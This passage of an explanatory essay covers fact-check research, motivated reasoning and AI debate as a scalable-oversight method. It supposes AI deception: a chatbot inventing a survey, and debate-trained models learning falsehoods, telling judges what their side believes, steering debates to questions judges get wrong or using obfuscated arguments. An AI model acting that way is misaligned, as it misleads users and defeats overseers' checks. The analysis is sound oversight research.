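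In one of Coppock's experiments, people read a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, arguing for a single 14.5 percent rate of income tax. They then rated a flat tax on a scale from 1 to 7, as did a control group that read nothing. Among 860 people recruited online, the article raised support by 1.13 points among Republicans and 0.54 among Democrats. Among 518 policy professionals, such as congressional staff and journalists, the increases were 0.52 and 0.29. Even Democrats moved towards a Republican senator's proposal, but Republicans moved about twice as far. Coppock calls these differences mild, but they look more important if the question is whether group loyalty affects persuasion. Republicans may, however, have responded to the senator's party as well as to his arguments.

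The article also argued for a policy, whereas a correction concerns a fact. Nyhan, Porter and colleagues ran a closer test. Trump had said in his speech to the 2016 Republican convention that crime was rising. That September, the researchers showed some people a news article about the speech with a fact-check based on FBI figures, which showed a long decline in crime. Others read an article about birdwatching. Everyone then rated how crime had changed over the previous ten years, from 1 for a large fall to 5 for a large rise. In a sample of about a thousand Trump and Clinton supporters, the average rating among Trump supporters was 4.17 without the fact-check and 3.31 with it, and among Clinton supporters it was 3.64 without it and 2.70 with it. Both averages fell by about nine tenths of a point, much as in the invented example, and the Trump supporters' average was still above the middle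 of the scale.

Other corrections have worked less evenly. Nyhan and colleagues note that in Wood and Porter's experiments, the size of the response depended on ideology for about 80 percent of the issues. Wood told Poynter that people are "extra happy to adopt a factual correction" when it lets them contradict the other team. There is therefore much better evidence that corrections move every group than that they move every group equally.

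This view is also compatible with motivated reasoning. In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), five political scientists discuss Coppock's book. Andrew Little argues that it was a mistake to think motivated reasoning implied backfire. He expects it to weaken the effect of evidence, which could help explain why the two sides never converge. James Druckman points out that Coppock's experiments neither measured nor changed people's motives, so they cannot show that those motives are absent.

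Some of the apparent conflict with Kahan probably arises because the two camps gave people different tasks. In the gun-ban experiment, participants had to work out the answer themselves and could stop as soon as they reached one they liked. Nyhan and colleagues told people that the crime rate had fallen and named the source. A person who would never have reached an unwelcome conclusion alone may still accept it when told it plainly.

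Coppock also leaves out what he calls group cues, which are messages about which groups support which positions. He thinks these cues can be powerful and can push the parties in opposite directions. In the 1970s and 1980s, Republicans and Democrats held almost identical average views on when abortion should be legal, but they have moved apart since. By contrast, support for same-sex marriage rose in all 25 groups that the Pew Research Center tracked between 2001 and 2019, including by 28 points among Democrats and 16 among Republicans. One explanation Coppock offers is that people heard more arguments about marriage and more group cues about abortion. Opponents of abortion may also have moved into the Republican party, and supporters out of it.

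John Sides, another critic, thinks this exclusion is a serious limitation because so much political communication carries group cues. The crime experiment gives some idea of how much these cues matter. Some participants also read a reply from Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, who rejected the FBI's statistics. Trump supporters who read his reply averaged 3.62, compared with 3.31 for those who read the fact-check alone and 4.17 for those who read no fact-check. His denial seems to have undone about a third of the correction's effect. Sides also points out that participants in an experiment have to look at the correction, whereas most people outside one can avoid it.

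### How long the effects last

The effects of corrections also fade. Coppock estimates that between a third and a half of a persuasive message's original effect remains ten days after people read it. He has followed people for longer in only one study, where the effect was no smaller after 30 days than after 10.

A British study found no remaining effect of a fact-check after about two weeks. During the 2017 general election campaign, Horvath, Stevens and colleagues (*Correcting campaign misinformation*, 2024) asked 1,841 people whether they believed an influx of migrants from the European Union had put the National Health Service under unprecedented pressure. Some then read an edited fact-check from the organisation Full Fact. According to the fact-check, this immigration cost the service £160 million a year, while new technologies and better standards of care had added ten times as much.

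The fact-check moved people towards disbelieving the claim by 0.19 to 0.30 points on a five-point scale, depending on which source the researchers named. People who had voted to leave the European Union were about as willing to change their minds as everyone else, except when the researchers attributed the fact-check to The Guardian, a left-leaning newspaper. An average of 16 days later, the effects were between −0.02 and 0.06 points, indistinguishable from zero.

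Fading on this scale helps explain why false beliefs survive even though corrections work. In April 2011, President Barack Obama released his long-form birth certificate to answer the false claim that he was born abroad. More Americans then believed he was born in the United States, but by 2012 belief had returned to its earlier level. Nyhan attributes such reversals partly to politicians and media outlets that keep repeating the claim after people have half forgotten the correction. Many people also never see the correction. In the weeks before the 2016 election, only 3 percent of Americans who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check.

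These explanations don't require identity-protective cognition, but groups still play a part in them. People hear the false claim again because they follow politicians and news outlets on their own side. A correction could therefore succeed with almost everyone who reads it and still leave the parties just as divided a year later.

### Accepting the fact and keeping the candidate

Trump supporters in the crime experiment liked Trump as much as before, even after accepting that crime had fallen further than they had thought. The researchers ran a second experiment on the night of the first presidential debate, when Trump claimed that thousands of jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio. A fact-check reported that unemployment had fallen in both states and that each had gained 70,000 jobs in a year. The fact-check weakened the belief that unemployment had not fallen, by 0.54 points on a five-point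 scale among Trump supporters and by 0.34 among Clinton supporters. Five days later, Trump's supporters were slightly less likely to say he had won the debate, but their voting intentions had not changed. Wood and Porter likewise found no effect of their corrections on policy preferences.

This should count as accepting the correction. The fact-check was about unemployment in two states, and people can have many reasons for preferring a candidate. Dropping a candidate over one wrong statistic is not obviously more rational than keeping him. Someone judging an AI debate about unemployment would only need to pick the right answer, and could still vote for whomever they liked.

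But the acceptance was somewhat grudging. Trump supporters who read the crime fact-check rated federal crime statistics as less accurate than did those who read only Trump's claims (2.7 versus 3.0 on a four-point scale). Yet their beliefs had moved towards what those statistics showed. Coppock thinks researchers have often confused how people rate evidence with whether it changes their views. People dislike evidence against their side and rate it poorly, which looks like rejection, but they still change their views a little.

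People may also accept a fact more easily when doing so doesn't threaten their place in a group. A Trump supporter can concede a point about unemployment and remain in good standing with other supporters, but it is harder for a member of a church that denies human evolution to accept it and remain in good standing there. Campaign fact-check experiments may therefore overstate how readily people accept corrections to the few beliefs that a group requires of its members. The experiments were still a serious test, because Trump had made crime and lost jobs central to his campaign.

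### What an AI could add to a fact-check

A fact-check has to give every reader the same evidence. One person may believe that 40 percent of guns change hands without a background check because a senator said so, and another because he bought a rifle from a neighbour without one. A fact-check that cites the 2015 survey doesn't directly address either reason. A chatbot could ask each person why they believe the figure. It could then tell the first that the senator's number came from a 1994 telephone survey, and the second that sales like his do happen, but that only 13 percent of recent buyers in the 2015 survey reported one.

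If people resist mainly because they have not seen good evidence on the point that worries them, evidence that addresses that point should work better than a generic fact-check. Even in their 2010 paper, Nyhan and Reifler expected people to change their minds eventually if the contrary information was plentiful and clear enough. Accuracy should also improve in every political group, though the gap between groups might stay much the same. Kahan's account predicts much less benefit on facts tied to identity. Experiments in which people discuss their beliefs with an AI can test these competing predictions.

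A chatbot could also reach people when they need a correction and repeat it after its effect has faded. Someone who hears the 40 percent figure again in a month could ask about it again and get the correction then. But people have to choose to ask, and those who are most certain have the least reason to.

Most of Coppock's experiments gave everyone the same message, so they don't show that tailored answers are more persuasive. If one article moves Democrats and Republicans alike, tailoring may add little. A chatbot might also persuade people just by writing more. Diana Mutz, one of Coppock's critics, recalls older studies in which longer messages were more persuasive even when they contained nothing new. A fair experiment would therefore compare the chatbot with a generic correction of the same length.

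The same openness makes people vulnerable to an AI that is wrong. Coppock stresses that false information persuades people just as true information does. If he is right, a chatbot that invented a survey to support the 40 percent figure would make both gun-rights and gun-control supporters more likely to believe that figure.

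## What AI debate assumes about the human judge

A chatbot can invent a survey without being caught because nobody else in the conversation has a reason to check. Debate adds an opponent that is rewarded for exposing the invention. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people can neither work out nor check on their own.

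People can train an AI by demonstration if they can do the task themselves, and by rating its attempts if they can at least recognise a good one. Neither works when an answer contains a flaw too subtle for the rater to notice. But a second AI might notice the flaw, and the rater might understand it once the AI points it out.

### The rules of the game

The two debaters, Alice and Bob, are copies of the same AI model. A human judge awards the win to whichever debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so neither debater benefits from covering up for the other.

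Many experiments order one debater to lie, but in the original proposal Alice and Bob choose their own answers and may choose the same one. The developer has the model debate itself many times and rewards whichever copy wins, much as DeepMind trained AlphaZero to play Go. If false answers usually lose, the model should learn to give true ones. After training, the developer can ask the model for an answer without running a debate.

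The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues illustrate it with a photograph of a cat that the debaters can see and the judge cannot. Alice says the animal is a cat, and Bob says it is a dog. Alice says that the middle of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye, and Bob says the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob has to explain that, and whatever he makes up must fit the rest of the picture, while Alice only has to describe what she sees. When they disagree about a single pixel, Alice reveals it to the judge and wins. Irving and colleagues don't assume that lying is this hard on every subject, and they say that only experiments can settle where the claim holds.

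### How one small check can settle a large question

Their clearest example is counting prime numbers, the numbers above 1 that only 1 and themselves divide exactly. In a small version, suppose Alice says there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Bob asks her to split the total between the two halves of the range. Her two numbers must add up to seven, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong number, and she has to split that one too.

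| Range in dispute | Primes according to Alice | Actual primes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 alone | 1 | 0 |

If Alice had put the extra prime in a different part of the range, Bob would have challenged that part instead. The judge only has to notice that 15 is 3 times 5. Each split halves the range, so a dispute about the first million numbers takes about 20 splits, and the judge still only has to add pairs of numbers and check whether one number is prime at the end.

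The judge sees only one of a huge number of possible lines of argument. If both debaters are strong, that line is still good evidence about the rest, because a debater with a better defence would have used it. Similarly, an amateur watching two professionals play Go can't evaluate their moves but can count the final score, and the winner is probably the better player.

Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how much time or memory they take to solve. They replace the judge with a computer program H that works in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Such a program can check a few facts but can't search through an exponentially large number of possibilities. In a debate of two statements about a question q, Alice makes a statement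 x, Bob replies with y, and H outputs 1 if Alice wins. Alice has a winning strategy if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

In words, there is something she can say such that H rules for her whatever Bob replies. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every" to the front of the formula. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if doing so takes exponential time. Without debaters, H could solve only the problems in P, those it can work out by itself in polynomial time.

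### What the judge has to do

The theorem assumes debaters who have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and judges who are "limited but free of error". It establishes only that a suitable judge exists for each problem. The proof does not cover a judge who was already sure of the answer before the debate began.

A human judge has to recognise that 15 is not prime and accept that Alice's total is therefore wrong, even after believing it for years. The judge must also let one exposed flaw decide the debate. Irving and colleagues worry about a debater who makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point that the opponent shows to be misleading. The judge should count the misleading point against that debater, but may still believe the convincing one.

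The only formal experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used a machine as the judge, a small neural network that recognised handwritten digits from six pixels. With six random pixels, the network was right 59.4 percent of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9 percent of the time. The network's mistakes with random pixels were fairly scattered, but the successful lies clustered around a few digits. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The researchers attributed this to a rule that debaters could reveal only pixels containing ink, so the honest one couldn't show the gap where an 8 would have had a line. The liar could exploit the network's blind spots even though the network had no loyalties. Judges who share a political loyalty would have blind spots too, probably larger ones.

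### Whether people believe what they want to hear

In a short section, "AI safety via debate" (2018) asks whether a debater can win if the opponent opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. The debater's rebuttal may rely on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't, and since a debate follows only one line of argument, the debater may never get to defend that premise. The paper cites belief bias as the reason for concern. It infers from its PSPACE theorem that above some threshold of judging ability, only the strength of the AI systems limits what debate can do, but it leaves open whether people are above that threshold.

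The paper lists five remedies in case people turn out to be poor judges. Developers could take a majority vote of several judges, give more weight to people who judge well, change the instructions or the setting, avoid using debate for questions that people judge badly, or train the judges. The paper supports some of these with psychological research. Keith Stanovich and Richard West, for example, found in 1997 that tests of cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predict who will show belief bias. The research on settings is less consistent. Some studies found that time pressure affects belief bias, but another did not.

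They cite a 2014 blog post by Kahan for the idea of changing the instructions. The post discusses the survey question on evolution, where new wording separated what people knew from what they believed. A developer could likewise ask judges which debater described the evidence correctly instead of which answer they believe. That might work well for a debate about what a survey found, but it would help less in one about whether the survey was right.

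Irving and colleagues took this remedy from Kahan but did not discuss his explanation of why people resist some facts. Their section is about individuals with prior beliefs and never mentions groups. This omission matters most for the plan to give more weight to able judges. Giving them more weight should reduce belief bias, but if Kahan's disputed finding about numeracy holds, it would also favour the people most skilled at defending their group's position.

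The authors also expect good debaters to learn to influence belief bias. This would help if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and hurt if not. They conclude that whether people are good enough judges is an empirical question. The authors think that if people fail on some class of questions, an honest admission of ignorance would be harmless, but successful lies could be disastrous.

### Debate as an amplifier

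Irving returned to the question with Amanda Askell, a philosopher who was also at OpenAI, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which describes debate as an amplifier. A biased judge who is willing to adjust when someone points out the bias may still decide fairly, because the honest debater will point it out, but a judge who welcomes any support for a prejudice will hear more and better support for it than any human advocate could provide.

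They suggest an experiment on hiring. An earlier study sent employers about 5,000 résumés and found that replies to otherwise identical ones depended on whether the name sounded white or African American. If two debaters had to argue about whether to call an applicant, the one against would have to give a reason, and a reason based on the name would sound plainly racist. Some judges who would have discriminated without thinking might then stop. Others might accept a more respectable-sounding reason that had the same effect.

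If debate works this way, it should improve the verdicts of judges above some level of ability and worsen those of judges below it. Irving and Askell warn that this threshold is "only intuition". Debate could make little difference for judges across a wide middle range. The threshold could also vary so much between questions that even quite strong judges fall short on many of them, as an excellent judge of contract law might on gun statistics.

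They hope to find or train "superjudges", by analogy with the superforecasters whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified in his Good Judgment Project. These were amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and kept it up for years. A short course in probability also improved ordinary forecasters' accuracy for a year or more. But forecasters eventually learn whether they were right, while a judge of debates on contested questions may never get that feedback, which would make it hard to improve.

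### What a mixed pool of judges would teach

An invented example shows how a threshold could arise when a developer uses many judges. The judges must decide whether 40 percent of American guns change hands without a background check. One debater truthfully says the figure is false, the other defends it, and both argue as well as they can. Gun-rights supporters, who welcome the truth in this case, pick the honest debater 75 percent of the time. Gun-control supporters do so 35 percent of the time, so the result depends on who the developer recruits.

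| Gun-rights supporters | Gun-control supporters | Calculation | Honest debater wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.35 | 59% |
| 30% | 70% | 0.30 × 0.75 + 0.70 × 0.35 | 47% |

Suppose the model gains 1 point for a win and loses 1 point for a loss. With the first pool, a model that argues honestly gains an average of 0.59 − 0.41 = 0.18 points per debate. With the second, it loses an average of 0.06 points, while a model that defends the false figure gains 0.06.

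With the second pool, the false answer wins 53 percent of the time and the true answer 47 percent, so a player does best by always giving the false one. With enough training, both copies would defend the 40 percent figure and compete over who could do it more convincingly. Training teaches the model to answer this question truthfully if gun-rights supporters make up more than 37.5 percent of the pool, and falsely if they make up even slightly less.

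The developer might easily miss this, because in a sample of 100 debates the honest side would win about 47, give or take 5, which looks like an even contest. Telling 47 percent from 50 percent with reasonable confidence takes more than a thousand debates on the same question, and the developer would already have to know which side was honest.

Human judges are also slow and expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict their verdicts and using it to judge most debates. If a narrow majority of human judges would rule for a falsehood, a model that simply outputs the most likely verdict would rule for it every time.

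The problem is worse if debaters can guess which side a judge is on, perhaps from the judge's questions. Against an opponent who always takes the opposite answer, a debater could tell gun-rights supporters the truth and win 75 percent of the time, then defend the false figure to gun-control supporters and win 65 percent of the time. With the first pool, it would win 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.65 = 71 percent of debates, compared with 59 percent if it were always honest. The model would learn to tell people what their own side believes, even though the pool as a whole favours the truth.

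With these numbers, an even mix of judges works as a precaution. The honest side wins 55 percent of the time, and it would also win 55 percent on a question where the falsehood suited gun-rights supporters and the two groups' percentages were reversed. But this works only if the group more likely to pick the honest side is further above 50 percent than the other group is below it. If the rates were 65 and 25 percent, an even mix would reward falsehood on both questions, because the honest side would win only 45 percent of the time.

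### When the last step is a matter of trust

A sceptic can accept the mathematics and still expect debate to fail on questions that matter to group identity. The prime-counting debate ends with a fact anyone can check, but a debate about background checks is more likely to end with the honest debater citing the 2015 survey and the other replying that nobody should trust gun owners to report their own purchases. The judge can't repeat the survey, so has to decide how far to trust it. In Kahan's experiment on experts, group loyalty influenced this kind of decision. Splitting the argument into smaller pieces may therefore just move the disagreement to the last piece.

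Training could make this worse. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that trained debaters may steer towards the questions that judges get wrong. Judges might make mistakes on only 1 in 100 of the questions people normally ask them. But if debaters learn to steer half of all debates to questions that judges get wrong, the judges will be wrong about half the time. In a debate about guns, for example, a dishonest debater would soon learn to avoid arithmetic and talk about which side each researcher is on.

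Defenders of debate can reasonably reply that the judge would be just as biased without it. Developers already train models on people's ratings of single answers, and a gun-control supporter who rates an answer about background checks has the same loyalties and hears no opposing argument. Debate only has to work better than those ratings. The honest debater can also address the bias directly, such as by asking whether the judge would have trusted the same survey if it had found 45 percent. Experiments on fact-checks suggest that people in every group move at least somewhat towards good evidence, so a judge who picks the honest side 35 percent of the time after a debate might have picked it only 15 percent of the time without one.

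Irving and Askell add that developers have more freedom than psychologists, who have to study people as they are. Developers can train judges, remove those who do badly and decline to use debate on some subjects. Few factual questions signal group membership, so excluding them would make debate only slightly less useful, if developers could reliably identify them.

The reply is convincing for questions like the one about guns, where researchers know roughly what is true and can measure how well judges do. It is less convincing for the questions debate is meant for, whose answers nobody yet knows. Irving and Askell admit that without some other source of truth, there is no way to measure whether a debate reached the right result. They propose to start with questions whose answers the experimenters know and work towards harder ones. This tests how well people judge known facts, and developers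 would have to hope that the skill carries over. Debate could also help judges a great deal and still not help them enough. If it raises the honest side's share of wins from 20 to 47 percent, a model trained on the verdicts would still learn the falsehood, because the dishonest side still wins more often.

### How the proposal stands in 2026

Irving, who later became chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute and left in 2026 to co-found the research organisation Resolution, has become more explicit about the difficulty. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), he and his co-authors observe that current oversight methods, such as the one in the 2018 debate paper, assume one person can give "a clear and correct judgement" on each small part of a problem. They expect experts to keep disagreeing about some parts. They think breaking up a problem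 still helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but that selecting and training judges will probably not be enough for the hardest research questions. This is much less hopeful than the 2019 discussion of superjudges.

He also co-wrote *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026) with Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues. They argue more broadly that training an AI to behave as people want depends on human judgement at every stage, from choosing data to checking the finished system, and that researchers have barely studied how good those judgements are. They name five bottlenecks: "biased and context-sensitive judgement", contested values, limited attention, difficulty in reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and the limits of what non-experts can verify. UK AISI's research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, draws on Irving and Askell's questions and still treats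 most of them as open, including whether judges do better when they discuss a case first or have more time to think.

Experiments have begun to fill the gap, and one of them, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), used human judges with prior beliefs. Simpler AI help has given mixed results. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on tasks such as checking facts and spotting unsafe actions by AI agents. Some participants saw up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, each with a short reason. On questions that Sonnet got wrong when answering alone, groups of three were right 36.7 percent of the time without this help and 20.6 percent with it. On questions that Sonnet got right, their accuracy rose by 7.3 points with the help. The researchers caution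 that the comparison doesn't prove the help caused either change, but it looks like people deferred too much to the AI. A debate might prevent some of this by giving the judge a reason to doubt the wrong answer.

Debate could fail even with an unbiased judge. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Irving said that none of the current methods of scalable oversight definitely works at scale. One unsolved problem is the obfuscated argument, a false argument so complicated that neither debater can find the mistake. The honest debater can say only that a flaw must exist, and the liar can reply that a real flaw would be easy to point out. A judge with no stake in the question could reasonably side with the liar.

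The judges with the most at stake may be AI safety researchers. Many organisations plan to use these oversight methods to check safety research done by AI systems, and Irving has said that "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work". A judge who has spent years on one such scheme, among colleagues who believe in it, might find ruling against it about as hard as a gun-control supporter finds giving up the 40 percent figure.

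## Is resistance a bias or reasonable distrust of the source?

When the gun-control supporter tells the chatbot that it is wrong about the 40 percent figure, Kahan would suspect that she is protecting her place among people who believe the figure. But she may simply distrust chatbots. Several critics of the research on motivated reasoning think that distrust of the source explains much of the evidence equally well. Which explanation is right matters to developers because the two call for different remedies.

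### Three people hear the same answer

When the evidence is an AI's word, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' theorem depends on what the person believes about the AI:

new odds = old odds × (chance the AI says this if it is true) ÷ (chance the AI says this if it is false)

Suppose three people each think there is a 20 percent chance (odds of 1 to 4) that the 40 percent figure is wrong. An AI then tells all three that the figure is wrong.

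| | Chance the AI says so if true | Chance the AI says so if false | Likelihood ratio | New odds | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 90% | 10% | 9 | 2.25 | 69% |
| Second person | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 0.28 | 22% |
| Third person | 50% | 80% | 0.625 | 0.16 | 14% |

The first person thinks the AI is reliable on this subject. The second thinks it would probably call the figure wrong regardless of the evidence. The third thinks it is more likely to call the figure wrong when the figure is right than when it is wrong, perhaps because he believes the developer wants to hide how many guns change hands without a background check.

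An experimenter would record one acceptance, one near-rejection and one backfire, even though all three people calculated correctly and none wanted a particular answer. The third person's opinion of the AI may be foolish, but that is a different fault from motivated reasoning.

Backfire of this kind requires the unusual opinion that the AI tends to say the opposite of the truth. If the person thinks the AI is useless, or that it gives the same answer whatever the facts are, the likelihood ratio is 1 and he should stay at 20 percent. *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation* (Druckman and McGrath, 2018) gives a plausible case, taken from the political scientists Lupia and McCubbins. Someone who overhears advice meant for other people, from a speaker who knows the subject but whose interests conflict with the listener's, may sensibly do the opposite.

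Groups can also polarise without any motive to defend their identity. The first and third people began in agreement and ended about 55 points apart after hearing the same sentence. Manghi's *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Ideological Bias* describes another way this can happen, using a model by Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2019). In the model, people interpret ambiguous evidence as support for what they already believe, then update their beliefs correctly on that interpretation. Two people could read the same mixed report and both become more confident in opposite views. Nobody in the model is defending a group, though it is debatable whether to call them rational, since they misread the evidence before updating on it.

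### Why the usual experiment cannot tell them apart

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, treats motivated reasoning as an extra term in Bayes' theorem. In odds form, it becomes one more number to multiply by:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio × motive

A motive of 1 leaves Bayes' theorem unchanged, and a motive below 1 pushes the person away from an unwelcome conclusion. An experimenter who asks for beliefs before and after a correction learns only the product of the likelihood ratio and the motive, which is 1.125 for the second person above. He would give the same answers if he thought the AI was nearly worthless, as in the table, or if he privately trusted it as much as the first person does, with a likelihood ratio of 9, but had a motive of 1/8 that canceled almost all of the correction's effect.

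Druckman and McGrath call this the observational equivalence problem. Druckman, who criticized Coppock for not measuring people's motives, makes much the same complaint here about the other side. They cite an experiment in which a message about the scientific consensus on climate change persuaded Democrats and less knowledgeable Republicans, but not knowledgeable Republicans. This result fits Kahan's account of clever partisans, but it would also occur if knowledgeable Republicans had less faith in climate scientists, which nobody had measured. Researchers tend to assume that a scientific report is credible and to infer a hidden motive when people reject it, although fewer than half of Americans have a great deal of confidence in the scientific community.

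Random assignment does not separate bias from reasonable distrust. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticise two common designs. One describes the same research methods to everyone but switches the conclusion, so that it pleases some participants and annoys others. The other gives everyone the same information but switches the party that endorses it. Both switches change more than participants' motives, because people usually have reason to think the conclusions that annoy them are false, and usually think a party they dislike is right less often.

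Kahan's experiment with the fictional author switched the conclusion in this way. Suppose a reader is 90 percent sure that a claim is false. He thinks the author is equally likely to be a real expert, who is right 90 percent of the time, or a fake, who is right half the time. By the reader's lights, a real expert would call this claim true only 18 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1), whereas a fake would do so 50 percent of the time. If the author calls it true, the chance that he is a real expert falls from 50 percent to

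0.18 / (0.18 + 0.50) ≈ 26 percent

If the author calls the claim false, the same reasoning raises the chance to 62 percent. The reader was right to judge the author by his conclusion, as Kahan's participants did.

### The case for motive

*Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (Ditto, 2019) defends the older studies, partly by arguing that laypeople also see them as demonstrations of bias. That argument is weak, because laypeople could make the same mistake as the researchers.

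A better defence is that the distrust may itself be motivated. The third person's low opinion of the AI strongly affected his result in the table, and he may have formed that opinion because the AI kept telling him things his friends would not like. If so, his calculation is correct, but his motive has already influenced one of the numbers in it. People also sometimes read too much into the critics' argument. Druckman and McGrath say explicitly that motivated reasoning may be common and that the evidence is too ambiguous to settle the matter.

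They do single out one study that changed people's goals directly. Toby Bolsen and colleagues described a real energy law to participants and told some that Democrats backed it and others that Republicans did. Without prompting, people supported the law when their own party endorsed it and opposed the same law when the other party did. The endorsements made no difference among people who expected to justify their position. Someone who used the endorsement purely as information should have kept using it when accuracy mattered more, so this points towards motive. But people who know they must give reasons may also read the law's details more closely and need the party label less.

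### Repeating the gun-ban experiment

Distrust of the source is a poor explanation for Kahan's result with the gun-ban table, because participants only had to say what the numbers showed. A person can think a study is rubbish and still read its table correctly. The experiment therefore seemed to be good evidence of motivated reasoning. Its most striking claim was that skill with numbers widens the partisan gap.

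That claim has not held up well. Stagnaro and colleagues list ten earlier attempts by others to replicate it. One, in Australia, succeeded and six failed. The other three had mixed results, including *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021). Kahan and his co-author Ellen Peters replied to early failures that small samples of whoever was available might not include enough typical Americans. A guest post on the Cultural Cognition Project site also questioned one of the failures, from a paper that mainly tested a way of reducing bias.

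Stagnaro and colleagues designed their own test to meet the objection about samples. They recruited 2,355 people, twice as many as in the original study, from a nationally representative panel that one of the original researchers agreed was suitable. Each person read a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes, with the same numbers Kahan had used. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. More numerate people did better whether they liked the answer or not, and the partisan gap was the same size at every level of numeracy. On gun control, the gap was about 19 points among the less numerate half and 2 points among the more numerate half, which is the reverse of Kahan's pattern, though the difference could be chance.

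The 9.3-point effect of political identity matters more here than the failure to replicate. Stagnaro and colleagues also asked what people already believed about each policy's effects. Prior beliefs had a separate effect of about 6 points, but accounting for them reduced the effect of political identity only to 8.1 points. Some of the remaining effect may still reflect prior beliefs, since a survey question measures beliefs imperfectly. Even so, people seem to misread an unwelcome table partly for reasons other than expecting a different answer.

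The effect does not appear on every divisive topic. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), 1,114 people read similar tables about lockdowns, masks, vaccines and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Democrats and Republicans did equally well on all of them. For some topics, both parties found one version of the table much easier than the other, which suggests that shared expectations affected their reading more than party did.

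### Paying people to be accurate

Another way to test for motive is to offer people money for correct answers. A few dollars may persuade people to stop giving answers just to support their party, but will not make someone who sincerely distrusts a source trust it more.

In two nationally representative surveys about the state of the economy, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) paid some people for correct answers and showed others an on-screen appeal to be accurate. Both methods significantly narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, by about half according to a working-paper version. They conclude that many people treat a factual question about the economy as a request for their opinion unless they have a reason not to. Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, paid people to judge whether political headlines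 were true. Across four experiments with 3,364 Americans, payment reduced partisan bias by about 30 percent, mostly because people became more willing to believe true headlines that favoured the other party.

Part of the usual gap consists of answers that people will change for a small payment. Some of them probably never believed what they first said. Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina (2022), in *Effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19*, distinguish such "motivated responding" from "motivated learning", in which people absorb welcome facts more readily than unwelcome ones. Others may have read more carefully once money was at stake. The half or more of the gap that remains when people are paid could be honest disagreement or the unconscious kind of motive that Kahan describes. Payment might not affect that motive, because a person who sincerely believes a falsehood will bet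 on it.

In 2018, Khanna and Sood found that when they paid people to report unwelcome facts faithfully, those people became more biased in judging how credible the facts were. So someone could repeat a chatbot's correction accurately and still think less of the chatbot for supplying it.

### Tests that remove differences in trust

Thaler found a way to remove trust in the source as a factor. He asked Americans factual questions with numerical answers, such as how many murders and manslaughters per million people there were in 2016, after eight years of President Obama. Each person gave a guess that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. A message then told them that the true answer was above or below their guess. The message came at random from a source that was always right or one that was always wrong, and they had to say how likely it was to have come from the source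 that was always right.

If a person thinks the truth is equally likely to be above or below her guess, a message telling her which it is gives her no evidence about whether the source is honest. She should expect an honest source to say "above" half the time, and a lying source to do the same, so the likelihood ratio is 1 whatever she believed beforehand. If a Republican still finds "above" more trustworthy than "below" when the question is about crime under Obama, the difference must have another cause.

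Thaler analysed the answers of 897 people who preferred one party, and paid them more for accurate judgements. They rated messages that suited their party as 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that did not. Ratings of messages about neutral matters, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. The pattern appeared on eight of nine political topics, was stronger among stronger partisans, and appeared again a year later with new participants. On political topics, people rated messages from the lying source as 6 points more likely to be true than messages from the honest one, because the lying source's messages placed the truth even further in the direction of their existing error.

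Some participants may have made a hasty first guess, then moved closer to their party's view when they thought again. On this possibility, Thaler notes that people did not spend more time on welcome messages than on unwelcome ones (14.6 seconds against 14.8). The experiment is the best evidence here that motive affects what people believe.

It also suggests that the motive is fairly weak. On average, people gave messages a 57 percent chance of being true. A 9-point gap around that average corresponds to multiplying the odds by roughly 1.2 for a welcome message and dividing them by 1.2 for an unwelcome one. If the first person in the table above had a motive of that size against the AI's answer, he would end at 65 percent instead of 69. This rough calculation assumes that motive works the same way when the evidence is strong. Thaler's participants were also judging a murder rate or a job-market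 statistic, and the motive may be stronger for the few beliefs that a group demands of its members.

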